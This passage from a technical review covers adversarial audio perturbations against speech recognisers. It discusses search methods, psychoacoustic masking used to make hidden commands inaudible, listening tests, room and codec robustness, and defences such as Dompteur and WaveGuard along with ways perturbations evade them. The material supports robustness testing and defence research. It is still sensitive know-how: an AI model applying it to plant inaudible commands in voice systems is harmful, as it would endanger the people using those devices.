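The published formula reverses the two terms, which would make the loss fall when the target character scores lower than another, but the paper's text describes the version given here. Each frame also gets its own constant c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest.

This loss needs one particular alignment, so the search first finds a working perturbation with CTC loss and reads off the alignment it produced. It then starts from that perturbation and tries to make it quieter. This reduced the perturbation by 7 dB, which more than halves its peak. But these perturbations work reliably only on a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often close to the target without matching it, as expected, because the loss makes one alignment the most likely frame by frame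 and ignores the others that beam search adds up. The −38 dB result therefore applies to greedy decoding, and the best figure for beam search is still −31 dB.

At 50 characters a second, every frame has to produce its own character, leaving no room for blanks or repeats. Only one alignment is possible, so the search could use the frame-by-frame loss directly. The fair comparison is therefore with the −38 dB result, and filling every frame took a perturbation with a peak ten times as large.

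Music needed 11 dB more distortion than speech, which Carlini and Wagner call "slightly larger" but is a factor of 3.5 in peak amplitude, and they allowed 20,000 steps for it instead of 5,000. They also noticed that longer spoken recordings were easier to redirect than short ones, and suggest that the search silences the sounds it doesn't need and keeps those that already fit the target. Silencing takes little distortion, as the first row of the table shows. Instrumental music contains no speech sounds to keep, which may be why it needs more distortion.

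A longer target has the opposite effect. Each extra character requires about 0.1 dB more distortion, so fifty more characters require roughly 5 dB. The two effects of length seemed to cancel out, though this result was not statistically significant.

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, which ran this kind of search on DeepSpeech with 109 speakers and 16 targets, from "yes" to long sentences packed with rare letters. The SNR ranged from about 40 dB, where the perturbation was quietest, to about 15 dB for some of the longest targets. The long targets also have fewer results. All 109 speakers have one for "yes", but only 47 do for a 123-character sentence. Dar and colleagues don't explain the gap, but some clips may have been too short, because at 50 frames a second that sentence needs at least 2.5 seconds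 of audio.

The silence result is probably the most important one in the table for robustness testing. An empty transcript deletes every word, which is a WER of 100%, and DeepSpeech could be made to produce one with a peak perturbation about a fifth as large as the average chosen sentence required. An attacker may care about choosing the sentence, but the lower figure is more relevant to a tester who only wants to know when the recogniser stops working.

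### Are these perturbations imperceptible?

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that relative peak level may not be a perfect measure, but say that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible. That is true of any sound, and the paper has no listening test to show that −31 dB is quiet enough. It compares −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, but people can hear that noise when the talking stops. The abstract's statement that the two waveforms are "over 99.9% similar" seems to be the same measurement, since −31 dB is 2.8% in amplitude, or 0.08% in power. Both figures compare peaks, and the SNR of such a perturbation can easily be around 20 dB.

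Carlini and Wagner's own web page of samples describes the difference as subtle and tells visitors to listen closely for it. A year later Carlini helped to run a proper test. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recruited 80 people online and played them examples made with the 2018 method:

- Listeners heard noise in 66% of the perturbed clips and in 19% of the clean ones.
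- Given both versions, they picked the original as the more natural one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- They judged the two versions identical 24% of the time, compared with 85% when the two clips really were identical.

Qin and colleagues conclude that people can hear these quiet perturbations. They made the examples from audiobook recordings using Lingvo, a Google recogniser, so the percentages may not hold exactly for DeepSpeech, but they are much better evidence of audibility than a decibel figure.

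The peak measure ignores a change's duration, timing and frequency, all of which affect how audible it is. In a five-second clip, a single altered sample gets the same score as a hiss that reaches the same peak at every sample, although the hiss has 80,000 times the energy. Qin and colleagues note that the method spreads its perturbation fairly evenly over the whole clip, including the pauses. The measure also scores tones of equal amplitude the same, even though a faint tone at 3,000 Hz can be easy to hear when one at 50 Hz is inaudible. Later researchers replaced the peak limit with limits based on hearing.

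### Access, delivery and the age of the recogniser

The search needs white-box access because every step uses gradients through the whole of DeepSpeech. It also assumes that the recogniser receives the altered samples directly as a digital file, because random noise can stop them from producing the chosen transcript. This can happen even when the noise is too faint to affect DeepSpeech's transcript of normal speech.

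Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* repository lists the project as discontinued and has been read-only since June 2025. The search is still used on newer models. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* used a version with 4,000 steps per clip as a standard test of four newer kinds of recogniser, including Whisper. The decibel levels in the table apply only to DeepSpeech and to the clips and targets that Carlini and Wagner chose, so a tester would have to measure them again for any other model.

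## Keeping a perturbation below what people can hear

Audio compression has long exploited the fact that people hear some sounds less well than others. An MP3 encoder adds a lot of noise to music but puts it where the music covers it. By 2019, two research groups had used the same principle to limit adversarial perturbations. Their limit, called the masking threshold, has a separate value for each time and frequency, below which louder sound nearby should hide the change.

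### How one sound hides another

According to the standard approximation, the faintest tone a young listener with good hearing can hear in a silent room is about 40 dB at 50 Hz and about −5 dB at 3,300 Hz.

Any other sound raises this limit for frequencies close to its own, an effect known as simultaneous masking. The inner ear works like a row of overlapping filters, and a strong sound hides a weak one in the same filter. These filters, or critical bands, are about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and about a fifth of their centre frequency above 500 Hz. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) gives two measurements. A band of noise around 410 Hz, at 80 dB, just hides a 410 Hz tone at 76 dB, but a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB hides noise around it only up to 56 dB. Noise is therefore a much better masker than a tone. Masking also spreads into neighbouring bands, reaching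 further towards high frequencies than towards low ones.

In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, but for only 1 or 2 milliseconds before it starts. A perturbation is therefore much easier to hide in the tail of a word than in the silence before it.

### Computing the threshold

The MPEG-1 standard, which defined MP3, describes two models of masking. Qin and colleagues used a version close to the first of them. (The standard recommends the second for MP3 itself, as *Example Codec Perceptual Model* notes.) Their calculation runs as follows:

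1. Cut the clip into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, compute the spectrum of each, and convert it to decibels. Shift the values so that the largest is 96 dB, since the file gives no clue to how loud someone will play it.
2. Find the maskers. These are the local peaks that lie above the threshold in quiet and are the highest point within half a critical band.
3. Work out what each masker hides. Let z be frequency on the Bark scale, where one unit is one critical band. A masker with level P at position z₀ hides sounds up to the level T(z) = P − 6.025 − 0.275·z₀ + S(z − z₀). The term S is zero at the masker itself. It falls by 27 dB per Bark below the masker and by 27 − 0.37·max(P − 40, 0) dB per Bark above it.
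4. Convert every T and the threshold in quiet from decibels to energy, add them up, and convert the sum back. The result is the masking threshold θ for that window and frequency.

A single 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz (8.5 Bark) hides sounds up to 71.6 dB at its own frequency, 44.6 dB one Bark below and 59.4 dB one Bark above.

The first of these figures is at least 15 dB more generous than the 56 dB that Painter and Spanias give for noise under a tone. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone and regard this as the cautious choice, but the formula may still allow a noise-like perturbation that people can hear. The windows are also long (128 milliseconds for 16 kHz audio), so noise just before a loud word can fall in the same window and count as masked, although real masking extends only very briefly before a sound.

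The second MPEG model deals with both problems to some extent. It measures how predictable each part of the spectrum is from the previous window, which helps separate tones from noise, and it adjusts the threshold to avoid audible noise before sudden sounds. However, no model has access to the listener's volume setting or loudspeaker. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* explains that practical encoders often leave some of the theoretical masking unused for this reason.

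### More energy and less audible noise

Suppose one window of a recording has just four frequency bands, with the thresholds below. One perturbation is flat, and the other stays 2 dB under the threshold in every band.

| Band | Masking threshold | Flat perturbation | Shaped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 dB | 25 dB | 48 dB |
| 2 | 30 dB | 25 dB | 28 dB |
| 3 | 20 dB | 25 dB (5 dB over) | 18 dB |
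| 4 | 10 dB | 25 dB (15 dB over) | 8 dB |
| Total | | 31 dB | 48 dB |

Adding the band energies gives about 1,265 units for the flat perturbation (4 × 10^2.5) and about 63,800 for the shaped one (10^4.8 + 10^2.8 + 10^1.8 + 10^0.8). The shaped perturbation has 50 times the energy, so its SNR is 17 dB worse, yet the model predicts that nobody will hear it, while people will hear the flat one in two bands.

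Audio engineers demonstrated the effect with real music in 1993. Harley, in *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios*, describes hearing the same passage twice, both times with noise at an SNR of 13.6 dB. The passage was "grossly distorted" when the noise was flat, but the noise was virtually inaudible when it followed the music's masking threshold. Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the example to JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg.

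### Hidden commands in Kaldi

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019) used MP3's hearing thresholds in an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that they trained on more than 80 hours of read newspaper text. They had white-box access and fed it the altered files directly. They aimed to make it transcribe a command of their choice, such as "deactivate security camera and unlock front door".

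Their search never clips the perturbation at the threshold. At each step it multiplies the gradient for every time and frequency by a factor between 0 and 1, which is large where the perturbation is still far below the threshold. The factor drops to 0 where the perturbation exceeds the threshold by more than a tolerance λ, in decibels. Some of the perturbation can end up over the limit even at λ = 0, because a change at one frequency also affects its neighbours. Schönherr and colleagues therefore report the average excess over the threshold, φ. (As printed, their formula would count the parts below the threshold, but the results only make sense the other way round.)

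In the table, the WER compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's command, so a low value means the attack worked. Every search ran for 500 steps.

| Allowed excess λ | WER, speech clips | φ, speech clips | WER, music clips | φ, music clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2% | 10.1 dB | 1% | 4.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB | 14% | 3.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB | 32% | 3.4 dB |
| 10 dB | 93% | 4.7 dB | 60% | 3.0 dB |
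| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB | 77% | 2.0 dB |

The paper's headline success rate of "up to 98%" comes from a separate experiment that used 100 random pairs of clip and command for each setting and allowed up to 5,000 steps. The 98% applies to speech with λ = 40, a very loose tolerance. With λ = 0, the lowest rate was still 91%, for music, so the strict limit usually slowed the search rather than stopping it. But each extra step can add noise, and Schönherr and colleagues advise raising λ instead of running the search for longer.

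Before the search, they also used Kaldi to work out which part of the command best fitted each moment of the clip. At λ = 20, this cut the WER from 64% to 36% and φ from 7.0 to 5.5 dB.

SNR ranks the two settings misleadingly here, as in the four-band example. Successful perturbations had a mean SNR of 19.4 dB at λ = 0 and 21.8 dB at λ = 20, so the stricter setting (λ = 0) produced more total noise, even though less of it rose above the threshold.

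Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.6% on both the original and the perturbed clips, and nobody understood a hidden command. In the second, listeners rated the sound quality of several versions of each clip. The 27 listeners whose answers counted usually rated the original above every perturbed version, and gave the lowest ratings to the versions made without thresholds. Only one of the nine clips, a recording of birdsong, often got similar ratings with and without a perturbation. Masking had clearly improved the sound, but people could still hear most of the perturbations when they could compare them with the original.

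### Full sentences in Lingvo, with and without a room

Qin and colleagues came closer to an inaudible perturbation. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a neural network for the whole path from sound to text, and split the search into two stages. The first resembles Carlini and Wagner's method and lowers the peak limit by at least a fifth after each success. The second drops the peak limit and minimises

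loss(x + δ, t) + α · meanₖ max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation is below the threshold, so the search pays only for what people might hear. The weight α starts at 0.05. It grows by 20% at regular checks if the attack still works and shrinks by 20% if it has stopped working. Starting directly with the second stage worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to push under the threshold while it also has to fool the network.

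On 1,000 audiobook clips, each with a different target sentence of about the same length as the original, every attack succeeded exactly. The 80 people who had judged the older peak-limited perturbations also judged the new ones:

- They heard noise in 23% of the clips, compared with 19% of clean clips, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- Given the clean and the perturbed version, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time.
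- They judged the two versions identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that really were identical.

Someone who hears only the perturbed clip is unlikely to notice anything, but people who compare it carefully with the original can still hear some of the changes. Listeners got slightly better at hearing them in the second half of the session.

When Qin and colleagues added computed echoes to the clips to simulate a room, the success rate of these perturbations fell from 100% to 0%. They then made a separate set by searching across many random simulated rooms at once and allowing a higher peak, and afterwards pushed this set towards the masking threshold. About 50% of these new perturbations worked in new simulated rooms, but listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips, compared with 6% of clean ones. Neither set was both inaudible and tolerant of echoes, and the experiment used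 no real loudspeaker.

Later researchers reused both ways of applying a threshold. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses nearly the same penalty as Qin's second stage to protect voice recordings from cloning. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* uses masking thresholds in attacks on denoisers. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* tests tolerances of 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB.

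### Quiet by the usual measure, loud in the pauses

Most speech perturbations are made without a masking model, and researchers often cite only a decibel figure as evidence that they are quiet enough. Vadillo and Santana examined how reliable such figures are. Each of their perturbations had to work on any recording of one spoken command, which takes a louder change than fooling a model on a single clip. Even so, for every actual command, at least 89% of the perturbed clips had a relative peak level below −32 dB, a level treated as acceptable in earlier speech papers.

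Vadillo and Santana then split each clip into voice, which they defined as the continuous stretch with 95% of the energy, and background, which was the rest. They compared the perturbation with the recording in each part. Almost all the perturbations stayed below −32 dB in the voice, but about half were above −20 dB in the background, measured by mean amplitude.

The gap is larger for some clips on the paper's page of sound samples. Three that rate −32, −35 and −40 dB by the usual measure rate −7, −8 and −19 dB by the proposed one. These are single demonstration clips rather than averages. The pauses may not account for the entire gap, because the proposed measure uses the mean amplitude of the background, while the usual one uses the peak of the whole clip. The two measures also rank the clips differently. Another clip rates −30 dB by the usual measure, 2 dB worse than the first, but −13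 dB by the proposed one, 6 dB better.

Their listening test confirmed that the usual measure is unreliable. Listeners identified the right command about 94% of the time, and perturbation did not reduce their accuracy. But they judged only 33% of the perturbed clips to be free of obvious artificial noise, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones. The experiment varied the loudness of whole clips, not the position of the noise within them, so it supports the point about pauses only indirectly.

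### What a listening test can establish

The direct comparison in that study was an ABX test. A listener hears a clean clip and a perturbed clip as A and B, in either order, then hears one of them again as X and has to say which it was. Guessing gives 50%, so a score well above that shows that people can hear a difference, as with Vadillo and Santana's quiet clips and those of medium loudness (91.7%).

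A score near 50% is weak evidence that listeners can't hear the difference. On loud clips, listeners answered correctly in 20 of 36 trials (95% confidence interval 38% to 72%). If they heard the difference in some trials and guessed in the rest, a true rate of 72% would mean they heard it 44% of the time. An average can also hide a good listener. Six people did six trials each, so if one had heard every difference and the other five had guessed, the expected score would have been 21, one more than the actual score.

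ABX is also a stricter test than most real situations, because an ordinary listener has no clean copy to compare against. Asking whether a single clip contains noise is closer to normal listening, but the answers depend on what else people hear in the session. Qin's listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips in the first study, but in only 6% when the other clips were obviously noisy. Perturbed clips therefore need to be tested in the same session as clean ones. Similarly, a test that asks whether two clips are identical needs to include some identical pairs, since Qin's listeners wrongly heard a difference in 15% of such pairs. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes a test in which 9 of the 30 pairs each person judged were identical.

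The quality ratings in the Kaldi study came from a MUSHRA test, in which listeners score several versions of a clip from 0 to 100, including a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately bad version called the anchor. The researchers use the hidden copy to identify careless listeners and discard their results. MUSHRA is good for ranking versions with clear flaws, but Vadillo and Santana point out that small flaws call for other tests. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) used a related method, in which 200 volunteers chose which of two perturbed clips was closer to the original. This method can rank two perturbations, but it doesn't show whether either is audible.

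Transcription tests measure whether speech is still intelligible, not whether people can hear the perturbation. If people type the same words with and without it, the model's mistake is a real one, but they may still have heard plenty of noise. The presentation of the audio also matters. In the survey of 25 colleagues and friends in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), the audio player displayed a small picture of each waveform, which might have helped some of them spot a change.

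### Removing what people cannot hear

One way to stop a recogniser from responding to sound that people can't hear is to delete that sound before recognition. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, did this with Kaldi. Their filter computes the masking threshold and sets to zero every part of the spectrum that doesn't exceed it by at least a margin Φ. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They then trained the recogniser from scratch on the filtered audio.

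Ordinary Kaldi uses the inaudible parts of the audio. Its word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered those parts out without retraining the system. The retrained version reached 6.10% on filtered speech at Φ = 0.

To test the defence fairly, the researchers computed gradients through both filters and put no limit on the perturbation. They tried to make 50 clips, each about five seconds long, transcribe as "send secret financial report". They measured how loud the perturbation was relative to the speech by segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which averages the SNR in decibels over 16-millisecond pieces, so a pause counts as much as a loud syllable of the same length.

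| System | WER on clean speech | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

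The paper's best-known figure, 24.33 dB, is the drop in mean segmental SNR from 8.71 dB (Kaldi, attack with masking) to −15.62 dB (Dompteur at Φ = 12). It measures how much louder the perturbations became relative to the speech. At Φ = 12 they were 15.62 dB louder than the speech, by the same average. Only two attacks succeeded at that setting, too few for a reliable mean, but the 48 failures suggest that most clips would have needed an even louder perturbation or could not be turned into the command at all.

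At Φ = 12, WER is 1.47 percentage points higher than with ordinary Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues report an increase of 1.82 points because their baseline is their best model, which used only the frequency filter and had a WER of 5.55%.

Deleting only the sound that the model predicts to be inaudible gave little protection. At Φ = 0 every attack still worked, and the perturbations were only 2.4 dB louder than those against ordinary Kaldi without masking. Most of the protection came from the larger margins, which also delete sound that people can hear. This probably explains much of the loss of accuracy.

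In a MUSHRA test, 355 people recruited online rated the versions of each clip very differently for quality. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that listeners can easily tell adversarial examples against Dompteur from clean audio. Their main statistical test covers all six versions together, including the original and the anchor, so it can't establish this alone. But at Φ = 12 the noise is louder than the speech, so it would be surprising if listeners hadn't heard it.

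All these attacks had to insert a particular command. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't test how small a perturbation would merely spoil the transcript. On DeepSpeech, silencing speech took a much quieter perturbation than inserting a sentence, so Dompteur may be considerably less robust to ordinary transcription errors than the table suggests.

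## Perturbations that must survive a room or compression

Almost all the perturbations described so far reached the model as unaltered digital files. In everyday use, sound often crosses a room to a microphone or passes through a codec, the software that compresses it for storage or transmission. Both change the samples, which usually stops a perturbation from working. Perturbations that survive these changes generally have to be louder, which makes them easier to hear.

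### What playback and compression do

A perturbation found by search does more damage than random noise because it consists of thousands of tiny changes whose effects add up inside the model. Anything that disturbs the timing or relative strength of these changes makes the perturbation more like ordinary noise.

A room disturbs both. When a loudspeaker plays x + δ, the microphone records roughly

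y(n) = Σₖ r(k) · (x + δ)(n − k) + g(n)

Here g is background noise and r is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. It contains the direct sound followed by many weaker echoes. A 1,000 Hz wave is about 34 cm long, so an echo that travels 17 cm further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it. The same echo strengthens a 2,000 Hz wave. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes which frequencies the echoes strengthen or weaken.

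Speech recognisers can still transcribe ordinary speech accurately after it is played aloud and re-recorded. When Liao and colleagues played clean speech through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate (WER) was only 7.45%.

*Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows that adding a very short silence to the start of a file can stop a perturbation from making DeepSpeech produce the target transcription. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a shift of exactly 320 or 640 samples keeps the frames lined up with the sound as before and does not disrupt the perturbation.

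Resampling to a lower rate removes high frequencies. Audio at 8,000 samples a second can't carry anything above 4,000 Hz, so any part of the perturbation above that is lost. Codecs are especially likely to damage perturbations hidden by masking, because they save space by discarding or coarsely storing the sound that listeners are least likely to notice.

### Searching over many rooms at once

The usual remedy, which Qin and colleagues also used, is called expectation over transformation. At each step, the search passes the sound through randomly chosen simulated rooms and lowers the average loss over all of them:

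minimise averageᵣ loss(f((x + δ) ∗ r), t) + α · size(δ)

The symbol ∗ stands for the echo sum above, and size(δ) can be a norm or a masking penalty. Any perturbation that works in every room also works in each single room, so the quietest one that works everywhere is at least as loud as the quietest one for a single room, and usually louder.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports that perturbations could be much quieter when they only had to work in half of all playbacks. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* found an exception to the trade-off between robustness and audibility, as perturbations against denoisers still worked with recorded room responses under unchanged limits on audibility.

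### Optimising for hearing, persistence or both

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi measured the trade-off in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They tried to make a SpeechBrain recogniser transcribe each of 50 LibriSpeech clips as four different sentences, from "please open the door" to a line of eight words. They compared four searches. The first kept the Euclidean norm of the perturbation small, the second added simulated rooms, the third replaced the norm with a masking penalty, and the fourth used both the rooms and the penalty.

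The searches that simulated rooms used eight new simulated room responses at every step, plus faint noise and random timing shifts. In the table, WER compares the output with the target sentence, so a high value means the perturbation failed.

| Search | Found a working perturbation | Mean SNR | WER, simulated rooms | WER, real office | Clips rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.5% | 22.7 dB | 100% | 98.96% | 14% |
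| Rooms | 71.5% | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 94.80% | 2% |
| Masking | 95.5% | 7.1 dB | 100% | 99.95% | 36% |
| Rooms and masking | 76.5% | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 97.40% | 6% |

(The paper's own table swaps the office results for "rooms" and "masking", but its text and a second table support the order given here.)

Adding simulated rooms to the plain search lowered the SNR by 7.1 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude relative to the speech was 2.3 times as high. Adding them to the masking search lowered the SNR by 3.5 dB. But the resulting perturbations worked in simulated rooms, where those from the searches without rooms always failed. The average WERs in simulated rooms seem to count every failed search as 100%. If so, they make the results look worse than they are, and the perturbations that were found had a WER of only about 11% with rooms and 4% with rooms and masking.

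In the paper's table, the search with masking had an SNR 15.7 dB lower than the plain search, although the abstract says that masking improved the SNR. The result with masking still sounded better because the perturbation's energy went where the speech could mask it.

The 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean. When they could compare a clip with the original, they judged 44% of the masking clips identical to it, but none of the clips made with both rooms and masking. They judged two copies of the original identical 90% of the time. They also ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The masking version averaged 1.18, the version made with both 2.56, the plain version 2.58, and the version made with rooms alone 3.68. Masking therefore offset the loss of quality caused by the rooms, but it did not make a persistent perturbation inaudible.

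All the listeners still transcribed the speech correctly. Three heard extra words in the background, and one of them recognised "please" from the target sentence.

### From simulated rooms to a real one

In the office, with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, none of the perturbations in the table produced a complete target sentence, though those made with rooms often produced single words from it. The plain search's WER of 98.96% is not evidence of even single words, because it fell below 100% only where the original sentence happened to resemble the target. The perturbations made with rooms did worse at greater distances, with WER rising from 94.8% at 50 cm to 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres.

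One possible reason is that the perturbation can overfit to the rooms used in the search. For the shortest target, the researchers repeated the search with a fixed set of impulse responses. Simulated WER was 82% with 32 responses and 48% with 128, compared with 11% when every step used new ones. Drawing responses from different positions in one room worked almost as well as using different rooms, so the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room.

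Matching the simulation to the office also helped. When the researchers limited the simulated rooms to reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, WER for the shortest target fell to 74.8%, and 8.4% of playbacks produced the target exactly. They found this range by trying several in the same office, so the result may be optimistic for other rooms. *Imperio* (2019), which attacked a different type of recogniser, found that perturbations optimised over varied simulated rooms were more robust than those optimised with measured room responses. The rooms and equipment also differed, so it's unclear from these two experiments whether matching helps in general.

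The simulation also left out the loudspeaker and microphone, which the researchers suggest may explain the poor results. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested this by removing one part of a simulation at a time. The full version used more than 700 rooms, a filter to imitate the devices, and random time shifts. It produced the exact target in 4 of 10 playbacks, with a WER of 9%. It succeeded twice without the device filter, once without the time shifts, and never without the rooms, when the WER was 87%. Each version had only ten playbacks of a single file, so the gap between four successes and two could easily be chance, though the effect of leaving out the rooms is much clearer.

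To Protopopov's surprise, adding a masking penalty made the perturbations more persistent. With the full simulation, exact successes rose from 0 to 4 in 10. The improvement may be due to a longer search. The penalty increased only after the perturbation had worked in every simulated room, so the search had to meet that condition repeatedly and ran for 11.5 hours instead of one. The perturbations were still audible as noise.

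Attacks succeed much more often when they only have to spoil the transcript. Liao and colleagues edited a speech model's internal features to do this, which raised WER after playback from 7.45% to 78.23%. They tested 100 sentences from three speakers indoors at a fixed volume. They didn't play ordinary waveform perturbations for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing features makes a perturbation more likely to survive playback.

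### WaveGuard and perturbations that anticipate it

Compression is easier to study than a room because the tester can run the same codec every time. It also offers a possible defence, since a codec placed in front of the recogniser might remove the perturbation. *WaveGuard* uses a related idea to detect tampering. It transcribes a clip before and after distorting it and flags the clip if the transcripts differ too much.

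Against existing targeted perturbations, all five distortions it tried gave a detection accuracy of at least 95%. The researchers then computed new perturbations that had to produce the target both before and after the distortion. The level needed to defeat the detector varied greatly:

- With no detector, the mean relative peak level was −45.3 dB.
- Filtering added just 1.2 dB, and reducing the number of bits per sample added 8.6 dB.
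- Reducing the sampling rate and then restoring it added 12.6 dB.
- Rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram held out longest. Detection was still 84% accurate at −23.5 dB and fell to chance at −15.1 dB, a level 30 dB above the undefended one.

Filtering detected nearly every perturbation that wasn't designed to evade it, but gave almost no protection against those that were. When the defense rebuilt the audio from a mel spectrogram, perturbations worked only if they were plainly audible, at least with the search the researchers used.

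### Neural codecs under three searches

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural-network codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. Each turns short stretches of sound into lists of numbers and replaces every list r₁ with the nearest entry q₁ in a learned table, called a codebook. A second codebook then approximates the remainder, r₂ = r₁ − q₁, and so on. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. Using more codebooks preserves more of the speech and possibly more of the perturbation.

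The choice of the nearest entry is a problem for gradient searches. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers compared three ways of dealing with this:

1. Ordinary PGD ignores the codec, attacks the recogniser alone, and applies the codec only afterwards.
2. BPDA+EOT runs the real codec but computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. It averages over eight slightly noisy copies.
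3. SoftVQ-PGD replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. An entry e gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖r − e‖²/τ), and τ shrinks during the search so that the nearest entry increasingly dominates. The final test uses the real codec.

All three searches were designed only to make the transcript wrong. Each ran for 100 steps on LibriSpeech clips scaled to a peak of 1, so peak bounds ε of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 limit the perturbation's relative peak level to −60, −46 and −34 dB. Ordinary PGD used 1,000 clips, and the other two searches used 500 of those. The table gives WER against the correct transcripts.

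| Codec | Whisper, PGD, ε = 0.001 | Whisper, BPDA+EOT, 0.005 | Whisper, BPDA+EOT, 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, PGD, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA+EOT, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA+EOT, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – | – | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
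| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.5% |

On clean speech without a codec, Whisper's WER was 5.3% and wav2vec 2.0's was 3.9%. The neural codecs brought both recognisers much closer to these figures than MP3 or Opus did. All the codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, which used 8, so the neural codecs' advantage didn't come from compressing less.

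But the low error rates for BPDA+EOT on Whisper suggest a weak search. The attack took account of the codec and had a peak bound of ε = 0.005, five times the 0.001 used for ordinary PGD, yet it did less damage through all three neural codecs. A larger budget should allow at least as much damage. Prescott and colleagues confirmed that the search was weak by tracking the loss, which hardly moved under BPDA+EOT but changed much more under SoftVQ-PGD.

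SoftVQ-PGD generally produced the highest error rates at ε = 0.005, and the difference was largest with a small or moderate number of codebooks. Under ordinary PGD, WER was often lowest at a middle number of codebooks, which seemed to remove the perturbation without spoiling the speech. This advantage largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD, where WER often levelled off or kept falling as the codec used more codebooks, so the PGD results alone were not a sound reason to choose a middle setting.

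Even SoftVQ-PGD doesn't give the worst case, because the researchers used one schedule for τ throughout rather than tuning it for each codec.

When audio passes through a codec before reaching the recogniser, the system under test is the codec and recogniser together. A perturbation computed against the recogniser alone can test only whether it survives the codec, as in the tests that changed a recogniser's numerical precision. Testing the combined system's robustness requires a search that includes the codec and has a gradient good enough to guide it.

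A different kind of perturbation can expose the same weakness without being fitted to the defence. Liao and colleagues found that a low-pass filter in front of Whisper cut the WER from 61% to 16% under ordinary PGD, but only from 75% to 68% under their feature edits. The two kinds of perturbation were not matched in size, which may explain part of the difference. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that lossy compression is not a reliable defence, since a perturbation can lie in the part of the sound that codecs preserve.

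### Does testing a model alone exaggerate the danger?

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) studied systems that identify speakers rather than transcribe speech. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, they argue that researchers had been "overly pessimistic" by letting an attacker change a model's input directly and assuming that the only defender was a person listening. Real systems filter the audio first and can check it at several stages.

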